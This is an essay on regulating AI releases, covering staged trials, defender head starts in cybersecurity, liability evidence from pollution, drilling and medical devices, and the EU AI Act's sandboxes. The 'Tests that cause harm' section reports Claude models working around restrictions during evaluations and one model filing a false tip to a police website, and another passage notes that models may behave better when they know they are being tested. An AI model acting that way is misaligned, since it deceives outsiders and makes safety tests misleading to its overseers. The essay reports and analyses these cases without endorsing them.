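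A case from November 2026 shows how much a developer can know that outsiders do not. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to internal data about its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster.

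METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. METR had seen the evidence, but the public could not check which account was right. The disagreement does not prove that Anthropic hid what it believed, since two careful readers can draw different conclusions from the same data.

The reviews concern the speed of research, so they provide little evidence about how much harm a particular release would do. They suggest, however, that a regulator's access to information matters as much as its powers. An agency that could see what METR saw could use more of the developer's knowledge when it overruled the developer. The agency could also keep trade secrets from competitors, which would be impossible if the information were published.

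Many governments may not be ready to use such access. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, respondents to the national-security survey complained of a dependence on industry voices and "no independent capacity for evaluation". A regulator without that capacity might agree with developers because it had learned about the risks from them. Its approval would then add little protection, even though the measured difference between its beliefs and the developers' would be small.

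### When shared evidence closes the gap

People who start with different beliefs should move closer together if they see the same evidence and agree on what it means. In the worked example, society puts the probability of harm at 40% and the optimistic developer puts it at 10%. Suppose that a harmful system causes one noticeable incident per 100,000 uses on average, and a harmless system causes none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives these results:

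| Uses without an incident | Society's probability of harm | Optimist's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| 300,000 | 3.2% | 0.55% |

After 100,000 uses without an incident, society's estimate falls just below 20%, the threshold at which it would allow wide release. After 300,000, the two estimates differ by less than three percentage points, and both sides would release the system.

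Society's estimate, though, has grown relative to the optimist's, from four times as high to nearly six times. This hardly matters for ordinary harm once both estimates are low, but for a catastrophe, the decision to release could still depend on whether the estimate is 3.2% or 0.55%.

Evidence can also widen a disagreement if the two sides interpret it differently. Suppose a model passes a hacking test. The regulator believes that 80% of harmful systems would pass and only 20% of harmless ones, so its estimate that the model is harmful rises from 40% to 73%. The developer believes that both kinds are equally likely to pass, because skilled models help defenders too, so its estimate stays at 10%. The gap between their estimates grows from 30 to 63 percentage points, even though both accept the test result.

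Karger and colleagues found that their respondents disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about what very capable AI would do to growth and employment. If beliefs about harm follow the same pattern, tests of what a model can do will leave much of the disagreement between developers and regulators unresolved. A regulator would need evidence of what happens when people use the model.

Discussion alone does not reliably bring people's risk estimates closer together. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a four-month tournament in 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and took part in structured debate. The institute's later report found that the two groups still disagreed widely about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about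 0.4%.

A much smaller study found that the same event can raise some people's estimates of AI risk and lower others'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees had chosen to come, and they heard arguments rather than test results, so the study is weak evidence about how regulators would respond to a trial.

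Real-world events may do more than tests to settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. This suggests that people with different starting points respond to visible progress, though it doesn't show that their views are converging.

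### The releases of Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because its hacking ability had increased sharply. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The two releases look like staged testing, in which limited use is followed by a decision and then wide release.

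People learned a good deal about the model's abilities in between. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used the model to find and fix 271 security flaws, roughly ten times as many as it had found with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

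A regulator can learn little from these results about harm to outsiders. The selected organisations were using the model to protect software, so their use, however extensive, would not show how many criminals would try to misuse it or how often the safeguards would stop them. In the two-period model, a trial is informative because every tester harms other people at the same rate as later users. Project Glasswing chose testers who would do almost no harm, so the trial posed little risk but gave almost no information about misuse.

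It is also hard to tell whether the first stage could have changed the decision. In the paper's model, a test is valuable because it can do that. Anthropic already believed in April that the AI model was unusually good at hacking, and restricted access for that reason. The safeguards on Fable 5 address the same danger.

Two months of restricted use also did not produce agreement between Anthropic and the government. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the United States issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government may have been more worried about the models than Anthropic was, or it may have shared the company's estimate of the risk and cared more about which countries could use them.

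### A head start for defenders

Project Glasswing makes more sense as a way to give defenders time. Landolt and colleagues model each software flaw as a race between an attacker and a defender. Both have to find the flaw. The attacker then has to write a program that exploits it, while the defender has to write, test and release a repair, then wait for users to install it. Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides a better AI model can help the attacker more.

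They estimate the chance that each side completes a given step in a week with each model. For example, an attacker who has found a flaw has a 14% chance per week of writing a working exploit with Opus 4.6 and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps gives the following averages for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the attacker has a working exploit | Weeks until the defender sends out a repair |
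|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Everybody | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

On average, the defender finishes first only when it alone has the new model. Even then, users take about nine more weeks to install the patch, and an attacker can study the patch to discover what it fixes.

In the full model, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The actual interval between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 was about two months. But Fable 5's safeguards kept some of its abilities from attackers, so the defenders' advantage may have lasted longer.

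The figure of 168 days is much less certain than the argument for a head start. Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the weekly chances from benchmark results. They also had to choose the cost of delay, since no public data exist. When they varied the weekly chances within the range of the panel's estimates, some head start was still the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases. Commey's model of the same problem gave 1.72 years in its main example, which suggests that neither number should go into a regulation.

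A head start for defenders needs different rules from a trial meant to measure harm. The head start is useful even when there is nothing to learn about harm, as in Landolt and colleagues' model. It should go to the people who maintain important software and last until their repairs have spread. A trial should include ordinary users and last until it has produced enough evidence. If a regulator approved a wide release because the defenders' stage had passed without incident, it would be relying on evidence from people who don't represent ordinary users.

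Landolt and colleagues point out that the developer may also choose a shorter head start than is best for society, because it weighs its own cost of delay. That is a reason for a regulator to set a minimum, even if the two agree about the risk.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Even a trial on ordinary users has trouble ruling out rare harms. Suppose people use a system 100,000 times without an incident, and each use has the same independent chance p of causing one. The probability of seeing no incidents is (1 − p)^100,000. The largest p for which this probability is at least 5% is about 3 in 100,000. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the incident rate at roughly 3/n after n uses without an incident.

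A popular chatbot may handle a billion requests, so even a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 30,000 incidents. The trial results are consistent with that number, but also with zero.

Whether this matters depends on how bad each incident is. Suppose each use is worth 10 cents to society. If an incident does $1,000 of harm, then even at the upper limit the expected harm is 3 cents per use, and the trial has shown that the release is worthwhile. If an incident is a death, valued at $10 million, the expected harm at the upper limit is $300 per use. To bring that limit down to 10 cents, the trial would need 300 million uses without a death, which would make it hardly different from a wide release.

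A regulator with good reasons to think the system safe would expect far fewer deaths than the upper limit, which is not a best guess. But those reasons would have to come from outside the trial. The developer and the regulator would then again be relying on what they believed beforehand, which brings back the disagreement the trial was supposed to settle.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every incident and that the uses are independent. If either assumption is false, the upper limit is higher. If people notice only one incident in ten, the limit becomes 30 in 100,000, or 300,000 incidents in a billion uses. If 1,000 testers each make 100 nearly identical requests, the trial may reveal little more than 1,000 independent uses would. The limit would then be about 3 in 1,000, or three million incidents in a billion uses.

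Experts who deliberately search for failures can do better. Suppose their attacks make a certain failure 1,000 times more likely than it is in ordinary use. If 100,000 attacks produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use is 30 in a billion. But the multiple is hard to know, because estimating it requires some idea of how the failure comes about. For rare and serious harms, the best programme probably combines such attacks with a trial on ordinary users, because the attacks may miss failures that nobody thought to look for.

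### Harms that a trial misses

Small trials are poorly suited to testing for the harms that worry people most. Disinformation was the top concern for both researchers and the public in O'Donovan and colleagues' comparison, and Loakman and Lin's respondents judged AI's effect on the reliability of information to be its most harmful. Much of that harm appears only when a system is widely used.

Cybercrime was also among the top three worries, and a trial misses it too, in this case because a careful developer keeps hostile users out.

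Other harms, such as a homework tutor's effect on pupils' mathematics, take too long to appear in a pre-release test. Adding testers helps detect rare harms but doesn't make slow ones appear sooner. The regulator can delay approval, approve the system and monitor it, or look for an early sign, such as how often pupils try a problem before asking for the answer, although developers and regulators may also disagree about what each early sign means.

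A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so good trial results can overstate how safely it will behave afterwards.

These limits are more serious for some products than for others. Most of the harm that a tool for drafting advertisements is likely to do would be quick and visible, so a short trial should reveal it. General-purpose models are the hardest case, because a single trial has to cover every kind of harm.

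### Tests that cause harm

The models include harm to outsiders in the cost of a trial. Such harm can occur before any customer uses the system. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during the company's own tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

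In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. According to *Fortune*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and nothing in these cases suggests that testing is not worth doing. The delay may matter more than the harm, because even a developer running its own tests took weeks to notice what its model had done to someone else. This casts doubt on the assumption that a trial detects every incident, particularly when the victim has no connection to the tester.

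The company responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. If a model would send a false tip to a police website, the developer will not find out from a test in which the model cannot reach the site. Realistic copies of websites can recover some of the lost information, though a model may be able to tell them from the originals. A regulator that required tests would have to decide how much risk the tests themselves could pose to outsiders, which a rule about wide release does not address.

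### What sandbox studies measure

Finance is the field where governments have the most experience with supervised trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology companies in 2016, and more than 50 countries followed. If sandboxes help regulators make better decisions about new products, there should be evidence of it in finance by now.

In the best-known study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli and colleagues examined the British sandbox. They found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by about half. They also looked at whether the companies survived and how many patents they obtained. They concluded that the sandbox achieved one of its main aims, helping young companies raise money and innovate.

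The sandbox may have attracted the extra funding by reducing investors' uncertainty about the product and the rules that applied to it. Or investors may have treated admission as an official endorsement, whatever happened during the trial. Cornelli and colleagues could not rule out this second explanation. If it is correct, the funding is evidence of the regulator's reputation, not of anything the trial revealed.

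Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan re-examined the British sandbox in 2024 with a method that allowed its effect to vary, and found that the overall increase in funding was no longer statistically significant. However, they found that other fast-growing companies in the same industry raised more money after a firm entered the sandbox.

Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, makes the more basic objection that studies of funding and patents don't show whether the new products helped anyone besides the
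companies that took part, or how sandboxes affected the quality of regulation. Cornelli and colleagues, who found benefits for those companies, themselves warned that their findings "do not necessarily imply that sandboxes are unambiguously welfare-enhancing", since helping companies raise capital is only one aim, alongside protecting consumers and keeping the financial system stable.

Allen also doubts that regulators learn as much as supporters hope. The companies that apply are not typical of the industry, so a regulator may learn little from their trials about the firms it should worry about most. Close cooperation with a few companies makes regulatory capture more likely. Regulators are also limited in sharing what they learn, so one agency's trial may not help another.

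There is some evidence that regulators learn from sandboxes. In interviews, regulators from five jurisdictions told Alaassar and colleagues (2020) that working with companies in a sandbox had improved their understanding of the technology's risks and of the limits of existing rules. Macrae and Ansell (2024) observed a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis and found that it let officials explore what they did not know. Neither study shows whether officials later made better decisions, which would be much harder to measure than what they learned.

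Financial sandboxes also differ from the staged testing that Guerreiro and colleagues propose. A financial company usually enters a sandbox to escape some rules, whereas an AI developer that could otherwise sell to everyone would be accepting a limit on its customers. There is no reason to expect investors to reward that limit as they reward admission to a sandbox, and a fall in funding would not show that the policy had failed.

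AI products also cross borders more easily than most financial services, and joint trials between countries have a poor record. Allen describes an international network of financial regulators that invited companies to test products in several countries at once. Each company had to satisfy every country's conditions. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two led to live tests. The network has not run a second round.

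## Do liability and approval change what firms do?

AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. But in other industries, courts and legislatures have changed who pays for harm or who needs approval, and some of these changes affected only some firms. Economists can compare how those firms changed with how similar, unaffected firms changed over the same years, and treat the difference as the effect of the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

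### Parent companies and toxic waste

Some of the best evidence on ability to pay comes from a 1998 United States Supreme Court decision. A 1980 law, usually called Superfund, makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. The average clean-up costs $43 million, and some claims are far larger. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency sought $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, but the company filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction.

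When a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Before 1998, courts in some regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now pays only if it abused the corporate form or operated the polluting site itself. The decision gave parents new protection in regions that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

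In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used this split to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. They compared plants in different regions that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%.

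Several checks suggest that the decision caused the increase. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the decision, did not pollute more. Emissions into air and water, which Superfund enforcement mostly left alone, showed no clear change. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. These subsidiaries are the most likely to go bankrupt and leave a bill for the parent, so the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts the largest effect among them.

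Output and employment at the plants barely changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. However, the plants became 15–17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce waste. The ruling therefore affected how careful firms were. By analogy, a developer with better protection from liability might spend less on safeguards for its chatbot. The study provides little evidence on whether it would also release the chatbot sooner.

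The estimates rely on emissions that companies report themselves, although an official audit found that most industries' figures were within 3% of the auditors' own. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground emissions, so the estimates partly reflect plants that began to pollute the ground, and they do not mean that total tonnage rose by 5–9%.

Federal rules on handling toxic waste also applied throughout the period, which makes the result more useful for comparing liability with regulation. Firms that already had to follow safety rules still took fewer precautions once their parent companies faced less liability.

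A later ruling, the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, had the opposite effect. It made it harder for companies to escape certain environmental liabilities through bankruptcy, which left their creditors exposed to the cost. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that bond prices fell, lenders charged more, and exposed firms that released the chemicals in question polluted less. Tirole's theory of extended liability would predict these results.

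### Texas drillers and compulsory cover

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based the premium on a driller's ability to pay and its safety record. Small drillers faced the biggest change because they could previously have avoided paying for such damage by going bankrupt, while large drillers already had enough assets at stake.

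In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) compared the two groups using the state's administrative records and found that environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms. A chart from the study, included in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), shows that small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably in the two years after the change, while large drillers' violations did not change.

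Part of the improvement came from firms closing. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost drilling stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that drilling may have cost society more than it was worth.

In the Superfund case, liability changed precautions but not output. In Texas, it also changed which firms stayed in business, which is closer to a decision about whether to release an AI system. A requirement like the one in Texas would probably fall hardest on small AI developers. It would be harder to defend if insurers could not tell careful developers from careless ones, because it would then drive both out of business.

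This comparison is less well controlled than the one between plants with the same parent company. Small and large drillers differ in many ways, and anything else that affected small producers in 2001 could look like an effect of the law. But the insurance requirement is a simple explanation for why only small firms improved.

Firms can also pass their liabilities to someone who is less able to pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American oil and gas companies often transfer wells to one another, especially wells that earn little. These wells are particularly likely to go to companies with lower revenues. Wells produce similar amounts after a transfer, but their new owners are less likely to plug them, which leaves a risk of pollution. An AI developer could similarly sell an ageing model to a small company that kept offering it without maintaining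 the safeguards. A rule on insurance would therefore have to keep applying to the model after it was sold.

### When suppliers stop selling

These studies suggest that stronger liability reduces harm but may also reduce the number of useful products. The clearest example of the second effect involves companies that did not make the product.

In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to many industries, including makers of medical implants. They told implant makers that testing an implant's safety was not the supplier's job. Then jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone breast implants led to similar suits. Suppliers concluded that implants brought in too little revenue to justify the risk, and many stopped selling materials for any kind of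 implant.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have discouraged inventors for other reasons. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy from suppliers abroad. Falling demand is an unlikely explanation, since it would have affected both.

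The suppliers themselves lost little. Galasso and Luo found no significant effect on patenting in polymers, because implants were a small part of that market. Congress exempted material suppliers from this liability in 1998, provided they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer this recovery only as an illustration, so it is weaker evidence than the earlier fall.

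The estimated cost of the missing devices is at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure does not subtract the harm from injuries the devices might have caused, so it is not an estimate of society's net loss.

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because a few large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small ones. Suppose a start-up builds a homework tutor on a large developer's model. If the tutor harms pupils and the start-up goes bankrupt, the pupils' parents will seek compensation from the developer. The developer earns little from homework tutors, so it might refuse to supply the companies that make them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would similarly concentrate liability for catastrophes on developers, but its thresholds are so high that ordinary products would rarely trigger it.

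The comparison with DuPont is limited because DuPont sold a common material and did not design the implants, so making it pay did little to improve them. An AI developer largely determines how its model behaves, and liability gives it a reason to improve that behaviour. The 1998 exemption would not have covered a supplier with that much influence over the finished product.

Liability can also encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a study by Viscusi and Moore which found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research, though this is only a correlation. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors had less need of devices that prevent injuries. Together, these findings suggest that firms respond to liability by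 making safer designs when they can, and by leaving the market when they have little control over safety or little to gain by staying.

Lawsuits may affect releases more than research. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied leading medical device companies. After a wave of suits over one category of device, the defendants and other companies in that category introduced fewer new products. They did not file fewer patents, and the decline did not spread to other categories. A developer that saw a rival sued over a companion chatbot might likewise delay its own while continuing the research behind it. The study is probably the closest evidence on release decisions, although a category that attracts lawsuits may also be one where new products deserve more caution.

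### Medical devices without prior approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence before they can sell them. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facility. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of bringing a product through the process was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

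The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses, and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. It compared each with similar types that stayed in the same class.

In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many Class II devices substantial protection from lawsuits, which makers of Class I devices did not have. Moving a device from Class II to Class I therefore removed the prior review and increased liability, while moving one from Class III to Class II relaxed the review but left most of the legal protection in place.

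| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | Lighter | None in most cases |
| Exposure to lawsuits | Little changed | Higher |
| Patents | At least doubled | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| Companies new to the field | Up sharply | Up 72% |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalisations linked to the devices | Possible increase | Down 61–71% |

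The first column shows how much approval can discourage firms, especially new ones. After the move to Class II, the companies with the least experience with the FDA submitted about 850% more new devices, and the most experienced submitted about 50% more. Some of these devices already existed, but companies had kept them off the American market because approval cost too much. An approval rule for AI could likewise favour the large developers that can afford to learn how it works.

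The fall in hospitalisations in the second column is more surprising, since the FDA had stopped checking the devices before sale. Rogers attributes much of it to the threat of lawsuits, which companies now faced. Larger companies, which had more to lose in court, increased their safety-related patenting the most, and serious incidents fell less among small companies, where a growing share of claims ended in bankruptcy. In 2015, the FDA released another group of devices from pre-sale checks. The makers of these devices had already lost their protection from lawsuits, so their liability stayed the same, and their safety record did not change.

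These comparisons support the explanation better than the average does, but they all depend on incident reports, and the reporting system was changing. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier draft, Fiedler points out that the FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened around the same time. The years before these moves contain few reports, so they may be a poor guide to what would have happened without the moves.

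Rogers replies that the result is somewhat stronger after dividing incidents by the number of medical procedures for the 15 device types where this was possible. That corrects for changes in how often doctors used a device, but not for changes in who reported problems. The lack of any change after 2015, when reporting was more settled, is a better answer. The safety gain is plausible, but its size is much less certain than the effect on entry.

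The FDA also chose these devices because they seemed fairly safe. Fiedler doubts that the results for Class III would apply to other devices in that class. Rogers also finds that safety tended to worsen when the FDA relaxed the rules early in a technology's life and to improve when it waited. The estimated break-even age is about 30 years for a move to Class II and 63 years for a move to Class I. Both figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results.

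General-purpose chatbots reached the public in late 2022 and are still far below either age. The device evidence therefore does not support exempting a new frontier model from tests. It does support lighter treatment for familiar products with a long record, as long as their makers can still be sued and can pay damages.

### Vaccines with less liability

For vaccines, the government did the opposite, keeping the approval rules and reducing liability. Since 1988, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid people injured by vaccines from a public fund and sharply limited what manufacturers owe. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, found that vaccine prices fell after the change and found no effect on safety.

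They argue that where the FDA already requires a high level of safety, liability raises a manufacturer's costs without leading it to do more for safety, so buyers pay more for the same vaccine. Without the FDA, cutting liability could leave society worse off.

A single programme cannot prove this. Serious reactions to vaccines are so rare that a modest change in safety would be hard to detect, and the makers knew that the FDA could still take a vaccine off the market.

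The strength of the prior review could explain why less liability did no visible harm with vaccines, while more liability seems to have helped with devices. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, judged the review of Class II devices insufficient to assure safety, so manufacturers had plenty left to improve. The review of vaccines is much more demanding. Philipson and colleagues would expect liability to matter little for vaccines and more for Class II devices.

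For some years, an AI regulator's review would be closer to the Class II review. The regulator might test a model's hacking ability thoroughly but barely test its effect on schools. The vaccine result therefore only weakly supports shielding approved AI systems from lawsuits.

### What developers could pay

How far any of this applies to AI depends first on how much developers can pay. Alphabet, which owns Google, is among the richest. Its annual report for 2024 lists $95.7 billion in cash and marketable securities and about $100 billion in profit for the year. At $10 million a life, the cash and securities alone would cover about 9,600 deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion in harm, about a hundred times what they could cover.

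Young companies have less, but the leading ones can still pay for substantial ordinary harm. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But a start-up's stock market or investor valuation is a poor measure of what it could pay after a disaster, because much of it reflects hopes of future profit that would fade just as the claims arrived. Lenders with a claim on the company's data centres or chips would also be paid before the victims.

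The models usually cap damages at the revenue from the product. That cap is too low for a company like Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other products. In the worked example, the developer releases the system at once when it can lose only its revenue of 10 per user. If it could pay more than 20 per user, the threat of damages would be enough to make it hold back. A rich company with a modest AI business could easily pay that much.

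The rare catastrophe has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing 10,000 of harm to each party. In that case, by contrast, liability would stop an immediate release only if the developer could pay more than 40,000 per user, or 4,000 times its revenue.

The *Bestfoods* decision complicates this, because a group's wealth deters its AI subsidiary only if courts can reach that wealth. If Alphabet held a risky product in a separate company with few assets, courts might be unable to reach Alphabet's own $95.7 billion. Akey and Appel's results suggest that firms notice such protection and act on it.

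### Insurers that exclude AI

The Texas rule worked because insurers were willing to sell the cover. With AI, some insurers are seeking to limit it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026.

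An exclusion restricts firms more than a high premium does. A driller with a poor record in Texas could still buy insurance if it paid enough or improved its record. If no insurer will cover a product at any price, a law requiring insurance effectively bans every developer that cannot pay for the harm from its own funds.

Insurers are understandably cautious because they have few past claims to learn from, and one faulty model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurance works best when losses are independent, as most house fires are, because premiums from many policyholders can then cover the losses of a few. An insurer could survive one very large claim more easily than thousands of medium-sized ones at once.

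These exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build it. If Jack's firm is not insured for advice drawn from ChatGPT and cannot pay a client's claim, the client has more reason to sue OpenAI. Vitek's bankruptcy gave claimants the same reason to sue DuPont. Exclusions could shift liability towards developers even if the law stays the same, and some developers might respond by refusing to serve the riskiest professions.

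Separate insurance policies for AI could fill part of the gap. Their prices would also show which systems insurers consider dangerous, as the Texas premiums did for drillers. But an insurer can set such a price only if it can examine the system, which would take much the same access as a regulator needs.

### Tracing harm to one model

Harms in the industries these studies cover leave evidence of their source. Toxic waste stays in the ground where a factory put it, and a hospital knows which implant it removed from a patient. Even with this evidence, the average Superfund claim names nearly a dozen parties. The victim of a fraudulent email usually has only the message, which doesn't show whether a model wrote it or which one. The model's developer may have a record of the conversation, but if the fraudster ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no record at all.

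In the worked example, assume the developer can pay in full but victims can trace only some of the harm to the developer. The table gives the share of harm they must trace before liability stops the developer from releasing the system.

| When the developer decides | Developer suffers as much as one household | Developer suffers none of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before a test, with a 40% chance of harm | 44% | 56% |
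| After a test has shown that the system is harmful | 11% | 22% |

Before a test, liability works only if victims can trace roughly half of the harm. After the test, a much smaller share is enough because the developer can no longer hope that the system is harmless. This is another reason to combine liability with required tests, even for developers rich enough to pay every claim.

Courts have sometimes let victims sue without knowing who harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had been injured by a drug her mother took during pregnancy, but she could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to claim from the drug's manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A court could treat AI developers the same way when it was clear that a model had caused the harm, but not which one.

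Market-share liability would compensate victims better than it would deter developers. A developer with 20% of the market would pay for 20% of all the harm, whichever model caused it. If it installed a safeguard that prevented $10 million of harm, it would save only $2 million and its rivals would save the other $8 million. So it would not install the safeguard if it cost $3 million. Records that identify which model caused the harm would give developers a much stronger incentive, but users would lose some privacy.

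### From ordinary harm to catastrophe

The studies of pollution and drilling provide good evidence that firms take fewer precautions when someone else will bear the cost of any harm, and more when an insurer or lender monitors them. The percentages probably do not apply to AI, because the 5–9% increase in emissions came from a partial change in one kind of liability, in an industry with decades of rules and known methods of reducing waste.

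There is almost no evidence about catastrophes. The researchers measured waste, rule violations and hospital admissions because these happen often enough to count. Before deregulation, the medical devices had caused an average of only 0.2 reported deaths a year per device type, so Rogers treats the estimated fall in deaths as only suggestive. Nobody can compare how liability rules affect disasters that cost more than firms can pay, because no industry has had enough of them under different rules. Evidence about ordinary accidents cannot fill this gap, because the precautions that prevent them may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

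## What governments have adopted, compared with the models

Governments have had to write AI rules with little evidence of how such rules work for AI. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Europe limits quantities by banning some uses of AI and testing other systems in sandboxes before full deployment. The United States mostly waits for harm, then relies on tort law, consumer protection and industry-specific rules. Guerreiro and colleagues connect the American approach to a presumption that developers understand the risks better than officials do, and say that limits work best when developers and officials disagree.

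Laws as of December 2026 fit this contrast only loosely. Europe offers developers the option of testing on real users but does not require it, and its liability rules are about to become stricter in some ways than American ones. Two of the closest matches to the two-stage rule come from American states and cover medical prescriptions and driverless cars.

### Europe's optional sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American’s Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace its structure to Europe's product safety regime, in which manufacturers often check their own products against a standard before selling them. The Act bans a few uses and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems. A homework tutor that schools used to grade pupils would be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk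 uses includes education.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Articles 57 and 60 as evidence that Europe tests systems before full deployment. But Article 57 mainly requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other states, and developers choose whether to apply. The original *Article 57* set a deadline of August 2, 2026, which an amending law of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed by a year.

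Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, a developer and the authorities agree on a plan to develop and test a system, possibly in real-world conditions, for a limited time before it goes on sale. A developer that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still pay for harm to others. Guerreiro and colleagues proposed a similar combination of testing and liability in January 2024, but they would have made the test compulsory.

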